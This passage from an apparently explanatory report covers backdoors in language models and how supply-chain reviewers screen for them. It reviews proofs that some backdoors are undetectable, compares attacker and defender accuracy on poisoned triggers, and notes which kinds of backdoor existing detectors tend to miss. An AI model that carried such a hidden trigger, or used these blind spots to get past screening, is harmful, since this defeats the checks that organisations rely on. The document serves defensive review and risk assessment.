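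Undetectable has a precise meaning here. Let D be any inspection program that runs in a reasonable time, and let λ be a security parameter, which sets the size of the attacker's secret. The backdoor is undetectable if

$$\big|\,P(D \text{ flags a backdoored model}) - P(D \text{ flags a clean model})\,\big| \le \text{negl}(\lambda),$$

where negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks extremely fast as λ grows. Every practical check then has a detection rate almost equal to its false positive rate, so its AUC is about 0.5.

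Their first construction works against an inspector who can only run the model. It takes any classifier f and adds a check for a digital signature hidden in the input:

$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the attacker's answer} & \text{if } x \text{ carries a valid signature} \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Only the holder of the private key can produce a valid signature. To find an input on which the original and backdoored models differ, an inspector without the key would have to forge a signature, which cryptographers assume nobody can do in a reasonable time. Under that assumption, no feasible amount of testing will expose the backdoor. The guarantee does not cover an inspector who reads the weights, since they may notice the added check.

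The second construction does withstand an inspector who has the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple type of model that computes a large set of random features from the input and learns only how to combine them. The attacker uses the prescribed data and training algorithm but tampers with the random numbers that define the features. The result looks like an honestly trained model to any efficient inspector, if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

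Later proofs, as Khilar summarises them, cover more kinds of model. Choudhary and colleagues showed that backdoors in pretrained image models can also be undetectable to an inspector who has the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues found a class of deep networks in which even an inspector with unlimited computing power would fail to detect a backdoor. Draguns and colleagues built cryptographic circuits into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They showed that an inspector who has the weights can't activate the backdoor without the key, which is weaker than showing that nobody can notice the circuit.

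These proofs rule out a detector that works on every possible model. They don't show that the backdoors in circulation are undetectable, or that an ordinary language model fine-tuned on poisoned data is protected from detection in the same way.

### Whether the proofs apply to poisoned data

In these proofs, the attacker builds the weights or controls the random numbers used in training, but many real attackers can only supply poisoned examples. Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that backdoors learned from examples can't have the same protection from detection.

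The argument starts with the rule V that decides whether an input contains the trigger, so V(x) = 1 if it does and 0 if not. The poisoned dataset S consists of inputs whose answers reveal V(x). Training on S produces a model that gives the payload when V(x) = 1. Training has therefore learned V from examples:

$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ gives the payload on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

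If the backdoor works well, h_S agrees with V on nearly all inputs. A defender with an equally large set of labelled examples could run the same training and recover V about as accurately. The attacker therefore can't use this method to plant a V that is too hard for such a defender to learn. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because the examples are the model's only source of information about the key.

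Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In the easy version, the trigger was any list with a number of at least 512 in one secret position. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added the results and divided by 1,024. The list was a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. Half the examples were triggers.

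| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

With the hard rule, the attacker's models distinguished the training examples with 82% to 87% accuracy (guessing gives 50%) but could not apply the rule to new lists. For three published attacks, whose triggers are a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words, accuracy was similar for the attacker (79% to 90%) and the defender (80% to 88%).

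The main difficulty for a reviewer is the assumption that the defender already has labelled examples of the trigger, because somebody who downloads a suspect model has none. Kaneko says explicitly that reconstructing a rule from examples differs from discovering that a backdoor exists, and the proof covers only reconstruction.

In one experiment, the defender did try to obtain the examples from the model, using PICCOLO to generate inputs that might activate the trigger. The trigger was a set of up to ten strings that all had to be present. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. Three to eight strings required somewhat more, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. PICCOLO was also given the exact payload to target, which a reviewer would usually have to guess.

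The theorem also applies only when information about the trigger enters through the answers in the training data. It covers a supplier who unknowingly trains on a poisoned dataset, but not a malicious publisher who edits the weights, tampers with the random numbers or uses the secret key to choose training inputs. Even so, Zeng and colleagues' detectors caught most of the models in which they had planted backdoors by editing the weights.

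## Putting the checks in order: a worked review and its remaining risk

Suppose a company that makes payroll software wants a coding assistant for its 200 developers. Its engineers have found a third party's fine-tune of an open model with 8 billion parameters. The fine-tune handles the company's programming language unusually well, and they want to train it further on the company's own code. The review has seven stages, ordered roughly from least to most resource-intensive. The early stages turn up words and phrases that later stages can test.

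Reese and colleagues give some support for analyzing the weights first. In TrojAI, weight analysis took less computation than trigger inversion, but it did worse on large models, so a team shouldn't rely on it alone.

The costs below are rough estimates. Each model takes about 16 GB at 16-bit precision, so one 80 GB graphics processor can hold both the suspect model and its base.

| Stage | What goes in | What the reviewer runs | Rough cost | What counts as a flag | Who decides |
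|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files and origin | One pinned revision, the publisher's hashes, the base developer's template | File scanners, comparison of templates and settings | Half a day of work | Code that runs on loading, a wrong hash, an unexplained template change | Security lead. Either of the first two ends the review |
| Weights against the base model | Suspect, base model, six clean fine-tunes | Word lists from the weight difference, token scan | One to three days, mostly to train the clean fine-tunes | A word that is unusual among clean fine-tunes and doesn't fit the model's purpose | Reviewer, who tests the word later |
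| Outputs | Both models, coding tasks, ordinary text | Output comparison, a test for each feared behaviour | A few hours | A feared behaviour, or a raised token in a sensitive place such as a host name | Reviewer. The security lead rules on any feared behaviour |
| Trigger recovery | Suspect, words found so far | Microsoft's scanner, BAIT, ranking of candidates | Up to a day | A phrase that changes the model's behaviour in repeated tests | Security lead. A confirmed trigger ends the review |
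| Activations | Both models, several hundred groups of prompts | Training a reference to copy the suspect, then ranking the groups | A short fine-tuning run | Strange answers on a high-ranking subject | Reviewer, then security lead |
| The team's own fine-tuning | Screened company data, suspect, base model | The same training on both, fixed prompts at each checkpoint | Twice the usual training bill | Behaviour that appears only in the suspect's run | Security lead |
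| Final artefact | The merged and quantized files | Output and trigger tests again, new hashes | Up to a day | A kind of answer that was absent at full precision | Product owner, who signs the release |

### From request to release

The engineers begin with a one-page request. It names the exact revision, the claimed base model and everything the assistant will be able to read or do. It also lists the behaviours the company fears most, such as code with security flaws, code that contacts an unfamiliar host, and commands that read passwords. Several later tests depend on this list.

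The security lead then sets the stopping rules before the first test, because after two weeks of work everyone involved will want the model to pass. The request also has to include a fallback in case the company rejects the model. Here, the fallback is to bring the base model up to the same standard with more data and training, which would cost about $20,000 extra.

The files are in good order. The weights are in safetensors format, and the repository contains no code. The chat template has an extra line about formatting, which is probably harmless, but the reviewer replaces the template with the base developer's version anyway.

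Most of the words in the weight difference concern programming. One exception is "Kestrel", which ranks far higher than in any of the clean fine-tunes. Nothing in the model's description explains it, so the reviewer treats it as a lead to test later. The reviewer finds nothing unusual in the output tests.

To save computing time in the trigger search, the reviewer tests 500 candidates instead of ranking the whole vocabulary. The candidates come from the weight reading, the text that Microsoft's scanner extracts, and strings that the company's prompts will often contain, such as its name and file paths. Testing each candidate on 150 prompts takes 75,000 runs, or 25 minutes at 50 short answers a second.

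In a longer test of "Kestrel", 30 of 500 answers contain a security flaw when the word is in the prompt, compared with 25 of 500 when it isn't. That difference could easily be due to chance. The publisher says Kestrel is a code library in its training data, but this explanation counts for less than the test because a malicious publisher would have one ready too.

The activation check finds nothing of concern, so the company fine-tunes the suspect model on its own data. It also fine-tunes the base model on the same data as a second candidate. The version built on the suspect model solves 64% of the company's test tasks, compared with 52% for the version built on the base model. If the gap had been two points, the company should have shipped the version built on the base model and ended the review. Because the gap is twelve points, the product owner prefers the version built on the suspect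 model, provided the remaining risk is acceptable. After the quantized files pass the last round of tests, the owner records their hashes, the unresolved doubts and the name of the person who accepted those doubts.

### What a flag means

The chance that a flagged model really has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are among models like it. Let π be this share (the prior), d the detection rate and f the false positive rate. Then

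$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the check flags 85% of backdoored models and 2.2% of clean ones, the rates from Bulut's weight page. Among 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the check flags 85 of them. It also flags 2,198 of the 99,900 clean models. Only 85 of the 2,283 flagged models, or about 4%, have a backdoor.

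A 4% risk can still be a good reason to reject a model. If a backdoor would cost the payroll company $2 million and switching to the base model costs $20,000, switching makes sense whenever the risk is above 1%. The company can also try to lower the risk with a follow-up test. If testing a suspicious word confirms four out of five real backdoors and never wrongly confirms one in a clean model, a negative result leaves 17 real cases among 2,215 flags, or 0.8%. That is just below the 1% threshold, and a more cautious company could reasonably refuse the model.

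A platform that hosts models needs a second test before it removes any, because removing every flagged model would take down 2,198 clean models along with the 85 backdoored ones.

Running many checks also produces more false alarms. Five independent checks that each flag 2.2% of clean models would together flag more than 10% of them, so most flags in the table lead to another test, and only a few end the review.

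### What a pass means

For a model that passes, the corresponding formula is

$$P(\text{backdoor} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{\pi (1-d)}{\pi (1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)}.$$

If a model has a 1% chance of containing a backdoor and the check detects 88% of backdoors, as Microsoft's scanner did for those with fixed replies, a pass lowers the risk to about 0.12%. But that detection rate applies only to the kind of backdoor tested. If the attacker used a kind that the check catches 10% of the time, a pass lowers the risk only to about 0.9%.

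The next table shows how much the prior matters. The last two columns assume that clean models always pass.

| Prior | After a flag (85% detection, 2.2% false positives) | After a pass (88% detection) | After a pass (10% detection) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.001% | 0.009% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.7% | 0.012% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 100 | 28% | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 81% | 1.3% | 9.1% |

Nobody has a good estimate of how many public models have a backdoor in their weights, so the team has to use its judgement to choose a prior. The prior should be higher for a model from an anonymous account than for one from a well-known developer, and higher still if the model will handle something worth stealing. A team that can't agree on a number can do the calculation with a low one and a high one, and only needs to resolve the disagreement if the two lead to different decisions.

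### Checks that miss the same backdoors

Reviewers can multiply the miss rates of several checks only if each check is as likely to catch the backdoors that earlier checks missed as any others. In that case, two checks that each miss 12% of backdoors would together miss 1.44%, and passing both would lower a model's risk of having a backdoor from 1% to about 0.015%.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor. In 50 of them, a fixed phrase brings out a fixed reply, and in the other 50, a topic brings out flawed code. The first check catches 88% of the fixed replies and 10% of the rest. The table compares two possible second checks, one with the same strengths as the first and one with the opposite strengths:

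| Checks passed | Fixed replies missed | Topic backdoors missed | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 1.0% |
| First check | 6 | 45 | 0.51% |
| First check and one with the same strengths | 0.7 | 40.5 | 0.41% |
| First check and one with the opposite strengths | 5.4 | 5.4 | 0.11% |

With the similar check, the risk is almost thirty times the 0.015% that simple multiplication gave. More checks of the same type would hardly help, because nearly all the remaining backdoors are ones that such checks seldom catch. Even these figures are optimistic, since they assume that the checks fail independently within each group, and a weak backdoor may escape both checks for the same reason.

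Existing detectors share blind spots. BAIT and Microsoft's scanner both work best on backdoors that produce a fixed reply, and comparing outputs or activations misses backdoors that leave no trace on ordinary text. If the payroll company has time for only two checks that compare the suspect model with its base, it should therefore choose one that examines the weights and one that runs the model.

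### Adapters, unknown base models and APIs

If the third party offers a LoRA adapter, the company combines it with its own verified copy of the base model, using the exact revision the adapter was made for. Switching the adapter off gives the base model's answers, so side-by-side tests need only one model in memory. The reviewer can add a statistical detector if a calibration set exists for the same base, rank and adapter type. The output tests deserve more time because they worked much better than the weight page on Bulut's adapters. Finally, the reviewer tests the adapter on the quantized base, with any other adapters that will run at the same time.

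If nobody knows the base model, the reviewer tries to identify it. The tokenizer and matrix sizes narrow the candidates, and subtracting the right base should leave a much smaller difference than subtracting a wrong one. If no candidate fits, the reviewer can't compare weights or outputs with the base, and the activation comparison is weaker because it has to use an unrelated reference. BAIT, Microsoft's scanner and the detectors of Zeng and colleagues still work. With so much less evidence, the company should probably choose a model whose publisher names its base.

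A reviewer can inspect very little of a model that is available only through an API. Microsoft's scanner needs the weights, and BAIT needs token probabilities, which the provider may not return. Without them, the reviewer has only the text of the answers and can test for the feared behaviours, try likely triggers and run self-feeding chains. The provider may also change the model without telling anyone. *Development-time threats*, from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guides, lists addressing this problem among the goals of supply chain management. The company should ask for a fixed version, repeat the same prompts on a schedule and have the contract require notice of any changes to the model.

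### What official and industry guidance asks for

The cyber agencies of eight countries jointly released *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations*, which the Australian agency first published in October 2025 and updated in March 2026 (ASD's ACSC, 2025). The guidance identifies backdoor poisoning as a risk and defines it much as researchers do. It recommends that organisations use weight-only file formats, check hashes and signatures, and keep a registry of the model versions they have tested and approved. It also recommends an AI bill of materials, which lists what a model is made from, including the sources of its training data.

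These measures cover most of the payroll company's first and last stages. For the stages in between, the agencies recommend performance tests and monitoring, and they note that unusual outputs could indicate a backdoor. They don't ask for a trigger search or a comparison with the base model's weights. They mention tools that scan models for malicious content, but warn that the effectiveness of security tools "can be hard to verify". Each organisation decides which measures to adopt.

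The agencies write that pruning, compressing or fine-tuning a model before use can reduce some poisoning attacks. A team that follows this suggestion still has to test the result, or it could have false confidence in the model. Some backdoors survive clean fine-tuning, and quantization, a common form of compression, can activate others.

For models from less trusted sources, OWASP also suggests checking the architecture for unexpected components and running the model in isolation on standard inputs or random probes, while watching for suspicious system calls and network traffic. This is a good way to find malware, but a backdoored model that writes flawed code produces only text, so it would cause no suspicious traffic during the test.

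Some of OWASP's other advice doesn't fit recent evidence. It says people can't review a model's parameters because the numbers make no sense to the human eye, but Bulut and Khilar both extracted readable words from them, at least in small models. It also suggests adding clean training data to outnumber the poisoned examples, but this made little difference in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

OWASP describes a method for removing backdoors called selective amnesia. It first trains the model on clean inputs with random labels, which erases both the model's task and the backdoor, then retrains it on the task with a small clean dataset. OWASP reports that this is about 30 times faster than training from scratch. That figure comes from MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, so it is weak evidence about a language model with 8 billion parameters.

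OWASP also publishes a list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. In the 2025 edition, *LLM03:2025 Supply Chain* comes close to recommending backdoor screening. It recommends extensive adversarial testing of any third-party model in its intended use, along with anomaly detection on supplied models, which it calls an emerging technique. *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* also recommends monitoring the training loss and setting thresholds for anomalous outputs. Neither entry names a detector or an acceptable detection rate.

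OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August. According to HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)*, supply chain risks and poisoning each fell one place, to fourth and fifth. HackerDNA also notes that behavioural testing alone gives weak assurance when a backdoor can stay dormant, and that the remedy is to recheck the data, retrain or replace the model.

NIST, the US standards agency, hasn't finished the guidance that would apply most directly. Its project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS)* is tailoring the agency's general catalogue of security controls to AI, and one planned part covers adapting and using generative models. By 20 October 2026, the project had released a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts from data such as sensor readings. The *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) describes how NIST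 matches known attacks on AI to controls in the catalogue and then adjusts the controls to each use. This approach may not produce a specific test for backdoors, because the catalogue was written for computer systems in general.

The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, warns in *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that attackers can fine-tune existing models on poisoned data. HITRUST, which certifies organisations' security, requires them to inspect downloaded models before use and act on the results, but it doesn't specify what the inspection should involve. Many organisations would not know how to carry it out. MITRE's *SAFE-AI Full Report* observes that most will run models they acquired from others "with little or no method of determining the risks".

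Reese and colleagues make the strongest recommendation, which is that a dedicated red team or certification body should rigorously test models before anyone deploys them in critical systems. Until this is required, an organisation can follow all of the eight agencies' guidance without ever searching for a trigger.

### Limits after release

Because some risk remains, the payroll company limits the damage that a backdoored assistant could do. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to design the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. One way to apply this is to avoid the "lethal trifecta", an idea HackerDNA credits to Simon Willison, which holds that an agent is dangerous if it can read private data, take in untrusted content and communicate with the outside world. The assistant has to read private code and will encounter untrusted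 text in other people's software, so the company blocks its network access. The company also gives it no passwords, and a developer and a security scanner check all its code before the company uses any of it. The assistant works on minor internal tools first, in line with the gradual approach that US and Australian agencies recommended for agents in May 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*. The company logs every prompt, answer and command, along with the model's hash, so that it can search for a trigger if someone discovers one later. It keeps the version built on the base model ready as a replacement and practises switching to it. Switching models doesn't remove code that the assistant has already written, so the log also links each answer to the code change that used it.
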